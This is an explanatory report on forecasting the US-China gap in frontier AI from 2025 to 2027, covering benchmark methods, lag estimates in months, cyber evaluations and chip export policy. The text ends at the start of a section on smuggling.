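# Forecasting US-China competition in frontier AI, 2025 to 2027: the driving variables, the published predictions and their use in government planning

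## What is being forecast, and where the two countries stood in December 2026

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable general-purpose AI models. Forecasters try to predict how far apart the two groups will be over the next few years. Some large government decisions depend on the answer, including how strictly to control chip exports and whether American developers could slow down for safety's sake without a Chinese developer overtaking them. People in these debates often mean different things by "the lead". In December 2026 Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, recounted asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer.

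### The developers and the basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Building and running one requires compute, the processing power of large numbers of specialised chips. Some of the compute is used for training, which produces the model, and the rest for inference, which is running the finished model for users or other software. Training begins with pretraining, a single very large run that gives the model its basic abilities. Post-training then shapes how it performs particular tasks. Most of the best chips come from American companies, above all Nvidia. US export controls limit what Chinese developers can buy by requiring a licence to supply listed chips, chipmaking equipment or related technology to certain countries and companies.

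A finished model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Some developers keep the file private and sell access through a website or an API (a connection that other programs use). Others publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone with enough hardware can run and alter. American companies usually keep their leading models private, while many leading Chinese developers publish theirs, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). This pattern was weakening by the end of 2026. Alibaba sells its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, only through an API, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and Amazon has released its first open-weight model, as UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* reports. DeepSeek has stated in writing that it may withhold the weights of a future model if it cannot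 show a margin of safety against severe risks such as cyberattacks, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026).

A trailing developer can also learn from the leader by distillation, training its own model on the outputs of a more capable one. US security agencies have accused Chinese developers of doing this aggressively and without authorisation. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports that Beijing rejects the charge and calls distillation a common industry practice.

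These are the companies that matter most for the forecasts:

| Company | Country | Main products | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT models, ChatGPT | Began as an AI developer |
| Anthropic | US | Claude models | Began as an AI developer |
| Google | US | Gemini models | Search and cloud company |
| Meta | US | Muse models | Owner of Facebook |
| xAI (now also called SpaceXAI) | US | Grok models | Elon Musk's AI company |
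| DeepSeek | China | V and R series | Side project of a hedge fund |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen models | Online retail and cloud company |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi models | Beijing start-up |
| Z.ai | China | GLM models | Spun out of Tsinghua University |
| ByteDance | China | Seedance (video), Seedream (images) | Owner of TikTok |
| Tencent | China | Hy models | Games and messaging company |
| Huawei | China | Ascend chips | Telecoms company; matters here as a chip supplier |

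The Chinese half of the table could be much longer. Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the American frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies produce competitive models. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model called LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul counts this dispersal partly as a strength, since one company's failure would not take China off the frontier, but it also means that many developers have to share a limited stock of chips. A forecast about DeepSeek is too narrow to serve as a forecast about China, since the most discussed Chinese model was DeepSeek's in January 2025 but Moonshot's by July 2026.

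### Capability lag, compute and adoption

Forecasts of "the gap" predict one of three quantities, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

Capability lag is the time between the release of a US model and the release of the first Chinese model that performs as well on a stated set of tests. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, put it at six to nine months. A tracker kept by the engineer Sebastian Raschka shows a much shorter lag in the best recent case. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, and the two models had equal scores, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of his work. The choice of tests and models can produce an estimate of either two months or nine, which is a large difference for planning.

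The ratio of compute is how much processing power one country has relative to the other. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's capacity and thinks the gap is widening, because American developers receive the newest chips while Chinese developers have to rent or smuggle them, and Beijing presses them to buy domestic chips. China has a large advantage in new electricity supply. By Wang's count, it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against about 200 in the United States. But that electricity helps train models only if China has the chips to use it. Qian warns against assuming that having a resource means having a useful capability.

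Adoption is the spread of AI through each economy and military. A country could be half a year behind at the frontier and still get more out of AI if its factories, offices and armed forces adopted good-enough models sooner. Wang credits Beijing with an explicit focus on AI in manufacturing and better coordinated efforts to bring AI into the wider economy. Armed forces do not publish usage counts, so military adoption is harder to track and forecasts of it rest on thinner evidence.

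In the last week of November 2026, China led the United States in model usage on OpenRouter but trailed it in user preference on Arena. OpenRouter is a marketplace through which software developers send requests to many competing models, and it measures usage in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入* reports that Chinese models on OpenRouter's ranking list handled about 166 trillion tokens that week, 11.9 times the American figure, and led American models for the 31st week in a row. Arena is a site where users choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The highest-placed Chinese model in its overall ranking that week was Kimi K3, at 22nd, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

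China's lead in usage should be discounted somewhat, because the multiple of 11.9 covers only models on OpenRouter's ranking list. Another tracker, cited by UA.News, gave Chinese developers 73% of tokens and American ones 19% in a week ending around 3 December, a ratio of less than four. Token volume is also a poor measure of revenue. HeadTopics' *「Gemini 4 Neon」が好調なGoogleがAIモデルへの支出額でAnthropicを抜きOpenRouterで首位に* reports that Google had just passed Anthropic for first place in daily spending on OpenRouter, so American companies held the top two places by revenue while Chinese ones dominated by volume. OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers comparing prices. Among the wider public, American models took 81% of the app download market in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Lowy Institute analysis reported by UA.News. These figures establish a Chinese lead in adoption only in one price-sensitive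 part of the market, not in the economy as a whole.

### Why forecasters chose 2025 to 2027

DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering, on 20 January 2025. The Korea Times describes it as more cost-effective than similar American models, and Gul puts the subsequent fall in US technology shares at $1 trillion. Before R1, analysts could treat Chinese developers as years behind, and DW mentions estimates of up to five years. After R1, they debated a gap of months, so a forecast of the gap now needs specific dates.

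The window ends in 2027 because several forecasts published in 2025, of which the AI 2027 scenario is the best known, placed the automation of AI research around 2027 or 2028. If AI systems could do most of the work of improving AI systems, the country in the lead at that point could use its models to build better ones faster, and its greater supply of chips would let it run more of these AI researchers at once. A lead of a few months, which followers have so far been able to close, might then grow. Whether this would happen is contested, but anyone who takes the possibility seriously will care much more about the size of the gap in 2027 than in 2035.

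The same period looked decisive for export controls because China needs years to produce advanced chips in volume. Its developers would therefore depend heavily on foreign chips or scarce domestic ones through 2027. Wang thinks Chinese chips will need at least another decade to come close to competing with the leading American products.

That may be too pessimistic about what the chips can already do. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published figures from running its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT in its own service. Each Huawei chip earned about 118 yuan an hour at DeepSeek's off-peak prices. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* puts this at about 37% of what an unnamed competing chip earned. According to HK01, the industry generally takes the competitor to be Nvidia's B200 or GB200. The Huawei chip is therefore well short of parity with Nvidia's flagship, but plainly usable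 for inference. DeepSeek did not disclose what either chip costs to buy or power, and its figures don't cover training or how many chips Huawei can make. Production volume probably matters more through 2027 than the quality of any single chip.

### Main events, January 2025 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | DeepSeek |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek releases V3.2, after a year of updates to V3 and R1 | DeepSeek |
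| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek previews V4 | DeepSeek |
| June 2026 | Meituan releases LongCat 2.0, which it trained without Nvidia chips | Gul |
| July 2026 | Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, soon ranked third in the world | The Korea Times |
| 8 September 2026 | The FBI and two other US agencies accuse Chinese developers of malicious distillation | The Korea Times |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 | TecAdmin |
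| 16 November 2026 | Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights | TecAdmin |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | TecAdmin |
| 1 December 2026 | DeepSeek publishes code and performance figures for Huawei chips | Lianhe Zaobao |
| 3 December 2026 | DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing future weights | Exame |

### The best public models in early December 2026

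Industry and the press cite the Intelligence Index more often than any other ranking. It is published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. The edition introduced on 27 October gives a quarter of the score each to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Tests whose questions or answers are kept private account for 60% of the index, which makes it harder for developers to train on the questions.

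PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in November, with 65 points. GPT-6.2 Astra then entered in second place with 62, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 and GPT-6.2 Sol at 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google has since released Gemini 4 Neon, which does better than Carbon in Artificial Analysis' tests. When the index's new edition launched in October, the highest-scoring open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 46. Artificial Analysis reported that the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model had widened from 3 points to 12, but the new edition also changed the tests, so some of the widening may come from the new questions.

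Three rankings each put a different American model first. Fable 5.2 leads only at its maximum effort setting, where it spends the most computation on each answer; one step down, the leaders tie at 62, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology, but finds it weak at software engineering. Arena's voters preferred Gemini 4 Carbon.

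How far behind the Chinese models are depends on the task. Kimi K3 ranked 22nd on Arena but trailed Gemini 4 Carbon by only 39 points. Under the standard Elo formula for such ratings, that gap means voters would choose the Google model about 56 times in 100. In Arena's separate ranking for building web pages, Qwen4-Max came ninth and was statistically level with GPT-6.2 Astra. Alibaba claimed at launch that Qwen4-Max beat Claude Fable 5.1 on coding benchmarks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), and the web-page result gives that claim some support for one kind of coding. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third on the Intelligence Index in July to ninth by September because American companies had released new models.

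None of these rankings covers everything the American developers have built. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has verified. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

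## How the capability gap is measured in months

To measure the gap in months, a tester needs a scale that covers models released years apart and a way to find when American models passed the level that Chinese models have now reached. A ranking is not enough, because it gives only the order of models on a given day. The best-documented official method comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models. In May 2026, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested by then, about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

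### From test scores to points

CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers, in five domains. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 one day before V4 Pro came out, so comparing the two models is fair.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from some of the tasks) |
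| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real code) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (rewriting a tool in another programming language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (unpublished reasoning puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
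| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

A plain average of these columns would treat three extra points on a nearly solved mathematics contest as equal to three extra points on PortBench. CAISI instead uses a form of item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who answer exam questions of varying difficulty. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

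p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI estimates abilities and difficulties together from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gives the five domains equal weight and divides each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks.

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty δ cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities θ. CAISI scales ability so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in odds, as in chess ratings. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, a 460-point difference that multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. GPT-5.5 should therefore have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro solves 50% of the time, and about a 60% chance if V4 Pro solves it 10%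 of the time.

In the table, the odds differ by a factor of fourteen or more only on OTIS-AIME 2025, where GPT-5.5's perfect score makes its odds infinite even though V4 Pro missed only 3% of the answers. The overall scores on PortBench imply a ratio of about 4.5, and the two models tie on the PUMaC contest. Averaging should shrink the ratio somewhat, because a benchmark mixes tasks that both models nearly always solve with tasks that neither can. But the one-parameter model also assumes that a stronger model has the same advantage on every task, which is plainly false here. A single θ can't show that V4 Pro is close to the frontier in school mathematics but far behind it in hacking.

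The measured gap therefore depends heavily on the weights. Of the nine tests in the table, the three on which V4 Pro trails furthest (CTF-Archive, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench) carry half of their combined weight. Weighting domains equally is defensible, but giving most of the weight to science and mathematics would produce a much smaller gap from the same results.

### From points to months

CAISI next plots each model's points against its release date. For each country, it fits a straight line by least squares through the frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than every earlier model from that country. The lines begin with OpenAI's o1, when frontier models started to reason before answering, according to the appendix to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The vertical distance between the two lines is the gap in points. The horizontal distance is the lag, or how many months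 before the Chinese model's release the American line reached the same score. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

If GPT-5 scored about 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1260 some eight months later, the American frontier was gaining about 57 points a month. CAISI gives an error of plus or minus 28 points for V4 Pro's score, which is about half a month of progress at that rate. Sampling error therefore adds little uncertainty compared with the choice of tests.

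"Eight months behind" describes the past. It gives the age of the American model that V4 Pro matched, and many readers take it for something else, the time China needs to reach today's American frontier. The two are equal only if Chinese models improve as fast as American ones did. In general

time to reach today's frontier = present lag × (US speed ÷ Chinese speed)

Suppose that Chinese models gain 40 points a month instead of 57. (The 40-point figure is illustrative; CAISI has not published one like it.) They would then need 460 / 40, or eleven and a half months, to reach GPT-5.5's level, and would get there in April 2027 instead of late December 2026. The American frontier would have advanced in the meantime. A tester measuring the lag in April 2027 would find eleven and a half months instead of eight, and the gap would have been widening even while it looked stable. At 80 points a month,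 Chinese models would need less than six months to reach GPT-5.5's level.

In July 2026 the independent commentator scaling01 (2026) estimated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind in the backward-looking sense. For the forward calculation, scaling01 extended the trend of the best Chinese models and expected one to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The separate trends of Moonshot and Z.ai each gave a little under nine months. The forward figures are much less certain, because they assume that straight-line trends continue and because the Mythos Preview score was converted from an index that Anthropic calculates for its own models.

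### Saturated tests and held-out tests

DeepSeek's technical report presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The difference between a two-month gap and an eight-month gap comes almost entirely from the choice of tests.

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it can no longer separate them. GPQA-Diamond is nearly saturated. In CAISI's later round of tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on it and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, which taken alone would put the Chinese model level with an American one released a few weeks earlier. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. CAISI wrote PortBench and has not published the tasks, so no developer can have trained on them. ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set is also unpublished, though a few outside parties may have seen it.

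Chinese models showed the same pattern before V4 Pro. When CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, the model scored within a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and three points below it on GPQA. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40% and GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

Chinese models probably do worse on unseen tests partly because their developers train to the public ones, but the CAISI results don't establish this. PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 differ from GPQA in the abilities they test as well as in their secrecy, and V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive, which is public. A weakness in long tasks, where a model has to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes, would explain the hacking and PortBench results about as well as training to the tests would.

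A more political objection is that CAISI may be biased. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which writes the export controls on chip sales to China and so has some interest in finding that China is behind. Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench to check the results. However, CAISI states that it chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score to rule out errors in how it ran the model. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, without which the scores would have been 5 to 10% lower. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The gap on ARC-AGI-2, which comes from a private foundation, is as large as on PortBench. There is little sign that CAISI skewed the results, although it chose and weighted the domains itself.

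The developers have at least as strong an interest in the results. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI found that on PortBench it was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 and no better than V4 Pro. A developer's own results are best read as an upper bound on how close its model is to the frontier.

Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before. The estimated lag therefore fell from eight months to six within a quarter, but the two assessments covered different domains. Abstract reasoning, in which V4 Pro had done poorly, carried a fifth of the weight in the V4 Pro assessment, and CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 include no test of it. Some of the two-month drop may be real progress, but it is impossible to say how much without scores for both models on the same tests.

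### Stanford's 2.7%

In April 2026, a few weeks before CAISI published its eight-month estimate, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* stated that the performance gap between the United States and China had "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7%. The two findings are compatible because they rest on different measures.

The 2.7% comes from users' votes on Arena. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the lower rating.

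Dividing one by the other makes little sense, since the zero of such a scale is arbitrary. If Arena had started everybody 1,000 points higher, all its predictions about who beats whom would be the same and the gap would be 1.6%. The 39 points do have a meaning as a win rate. Under the standard formula the American model's expected share of votes is

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

or about 56 votes in 100, the same small edge that Gemini 4 Carbon had over Kimi K3 in late November. It is real evidence that for the questions people type into Arena the best Chinese model was nearly as pleasing as the best American one. It has little bearing on tasks that take hours, or on work whose faults a user cannot see at a glance.

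On both CAISI's and Arena's scales, a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in odds, but CAISI's scale measures the odds of solving a task, while Arena's measures the odds of winning a vote. Two models that both answer an easy question correctly will split the votes on it roughly evenly, even if one is much better at hard questions.

Press coverage made the confusion worse. The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%" from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older figures are differences in benchmark scores and the newer one is a ratio of Arena ratings, so comparing them reveals little about how fast the gap closed. Arena ratings alone allow a like-for-like comparison. Stanford HAI gives a gap of 5 points in February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 was rated 1,400 and OpenAI's o1 was rated 1,405. By this measure, the American lead grew over the following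 year.

These limits are clearer in the body of the report than in its headline. The report cites research suggesting that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the site, for example by developers who test several private variants of a model before listing one. It also warns that many popular benchmarks are saturated or contain invalid questions.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and evidence that appeared within days supported very different views of the gap. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Arena's users ranked it first for front-end coding (building web pages and interfaces) and level with GPT-5.6 Sol for text. Counterpoint Research (2026) gave the coding ratings as 1,679 for K3, 1,631 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for Sol. K3's 48-point lead over Fable means that users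 would prefer K3's page about 57% of the time.

Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the 35 tested vision or tool use, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or advanced mathematics. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

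CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) one week after the launch. They used two tests.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests how powerful an attack a model can build from each of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, where an attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable American models achieved it on an average of 20.

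The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest public models completed it in six or seven out of ten. The network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it is considerably easier to attack than a well-run company's network.

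The assessment rightly doesn't estimate how many months behind K3 was, because its overall cyber score for K3 rests on ExploitBench alone and so has wide error bars. CAISI's earlier round offers a rough guide. In that round, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. The two rounds are not strictly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the first and 24% in the second, but they suggest that K3 was somewhat below the American models that anyone could buy in the spring and far below the few strongest.

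In both rounds, the testers switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, such as filters that block dangerous requests. This is the correct way to compare what models can do, but the American models would have refused an ordinary customer's requests more often than these scores imply.

The web-page result and the hacking result are both sound. A person can judge a web page in seconds, and developers can collect many examples of good ones, whereas an exploit works only if every step in a long chain is right. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's uneven abilities. K3's results are evidence against using a single lag for "Chinese AI" in forecasts, because in the same month they ranged from ahead to far behind depending on the task.

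### British figures for cyber tasks

UK AISI had already measured the cyber lag of two earlier open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put them four to seven months behind closed frontier models, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The study compares open-weight models with closed ones, not countries, but both of the open-weight models tested are Chinese.

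The lower end comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that require ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at every level of difficulty. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. CAISI's separate cyber trend agrees with the British result for GLM-5.2, also putting that model level with Opus 4.6.

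The upper end of the headline range comes from "The Last Ones", a simulated network on which GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than the range implies, falling short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when new. UK AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them and because a model can stall for lack of either hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long task. Still, the lag was larger on these longer, more realistic attacks.

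UK AISI cautions that it probably underrated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It also cautions that the models they matched all came out before the large jumps it saw in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A four-month lag behind February's frontier is therefore no evidence that Chinese developers would match April's frontier by August, and the K3 results suggest that they did not. UK AISI's figure is useful mainly as a measure of how long defenders have to prepare, and the institute warns against applying it to other abilities.

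### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a statistical method close to CAISI's. Unlike CAISI, Epoch also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch is not a government body and relies partly on scores published by others, so its results are a useful check on CAISI's.

Epoch AI's direct comparison of the two countries covers 2023 to December 2025. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese score and counted the time since the leading American model last scored at or below that level, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model surpassed GPT-4.

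A newer estimate from Epoch AI (2026) compares open-weight with closed models from January to late May 2026 and finds an average lag of four months. The earlier estimate of seven months used a stricter rule for catching up, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Epoch resampled its data many times and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, so the open model only had to be close enough that the difference might be chance. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

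A third calculation converts the gap from points into months. Epoch AI puts the gap at 8 ECI points on average, with a range of 7 to 11, and a separate Epoch analysis estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes just under seven months. The same index over the same five months therefore supports a lag of four, six or seven months, depending on the definition of "caught up".

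The gap is hard to measure in months partly because progress comes in steps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, had an ECI of 151.6, slightly above GPT-5 (150.0) and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). GPT-5 was then eight months old and Gemini 3 Pro was five months old, so the lag could fairly be given as either eight months or five. Trend lines such as CAISI's smooth out the steps but react slowly if a country speeds up.

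Open-weight models have been a good stand-in for Chinese models, but they will stop being one if more Chinese companies follow Alibaba in keeping their best models private.

| Source | Comparison | Date or period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, general | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter rule |
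| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general | May 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general | July 2026 | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | July 2026 | 4 |
| UK AISI | Open and closed models, cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, general, on the ECI | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, on Artificial Analysis' index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The last two rows describe the same model in the same week. Artificial Analysis' index gave heavy weight to tool use and shorter coding tasks at the time, which suited K3. Excluding the Artificial Analysis row, the general estimates for 2026 run from four to eight months. Five to eight seems the most reasonable range for the first half of the year, since the four-month estimate depends on Epoch's lenient rule. These estimates do not show a clear trend. The British cyber series is the best evidence that the lag has shrunk, but it covers only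 cyber ability.

### Models that the public cannot use

All these methods date a model from its release. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University computer scientist who co-founded Z.ai, has objected that this makes the gap look too small, because American companies have stronger models that they have not released. His argument is somewhat more credible because his company would gain from the opposite conclusion. Epoch AI lists the same problem among the limits of its estimate.

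Counting from a US model's public release can understate the gap, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had a version of it from 24 February 2026, though perhaps not the final one. Anthropic announced it on 7 April for selected organisations only, and released a model of about the same strength, Claude Fable 5, to the general public on 9 June. When a Chinese model matches Fable 5, a tester who measures the gap from 9 June will leave out up to 15 weeks in which Anthropic already had a model that capable.

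The correction is smaller than it first appears, for two reasons. First, Chinese developers also finish their models before releasing them, so only the difference between the American and Chinese delays counts. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States adds about a month. Second, an unreleased model that is ahead of all public ones doesn't change the backward-looking lag until a Chinese model gets near its level. K3's lag depended on when American companies had reached K3's level, which they did publicly in February with GPT-5.3-Codex, regardless of any unreleased models Anthropic had.

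Hidden models do distort the gap in points, and therefore any estimate of how long China needs to reach the true American frontier. Government testers can correct for some of this, but only with models that companies choose to hand over. CAISI's July results, for example, included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had never put on general sale. It scored 80.1% on PortBench, against 41.7% for GLM-5.2. No outside tester has a comparable view of the models that DeepSeek or Moonshot has yet to release.

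## Foreign chips: purchase, smuggling and rental

Chinese developers have bought American-designed AI chips legally, used smuggled ones and rented others located abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rental supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggling another fifth, according to Hindustan Times. Over 2025 and 2026, Washington reopened legal sales, Beijing obstructed them, and Washington then moved against rental. Anyone forecasting Chinese models in 2027 needs to judge whether the action against rental will last.

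### Purchase

Since October 2022, American companies have generally needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, to sell advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market, such as the H20. In spring 2025 the department required a licence for the H20 too, which made it hard to sell, according to Capacity's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*. In May, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia celebrates dumping of Biden-era AI chip export rules* judged the government unlikely to relent. But in July the administration promised Nvidia its licences, and in August it agreed to grant them in return for 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

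Washington went further with the H200, which is far stronger than the H20 and has the same processing power as Nvidia's H100 but more memory. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship H200s to "approved customers" in China (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, 2026). BIS put this into effect on 15 January 2026, when it began deciding licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

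The rule published in the Federal Register limits shipments of a given chip to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States. Sellers must also show that the Chinese orders won't take manufacturing capacity away from American customers, and Chinese buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a hardware vendor's summary, also lists third-party testing and a 25% tariff.

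China has in effect blocked imports of the H200 to push its companies towards domestic chips, Hindustan Times reports, although a large number of H200s are said to be in Hong Kong. The block does much of what US export controls were meant to do. But US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so any H200s there are already past those controls, and Beijing could let them into mainland data centres whenever it judged the shortage bad enough.

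In 2026 Chinese industrial policy limited H200 purchases more tightly than American policy did, so forecasts that base China's legal chip supply on American policy alone are incomplete. Beijing could relax its limit quickly if developers lose their rented chips, and they would then lose less computing power than rental's present share of supply suggests. Washington still allowed H200 sales when it tightened the rules on rental in November. "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing," Trump said that day, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

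### Smuggling

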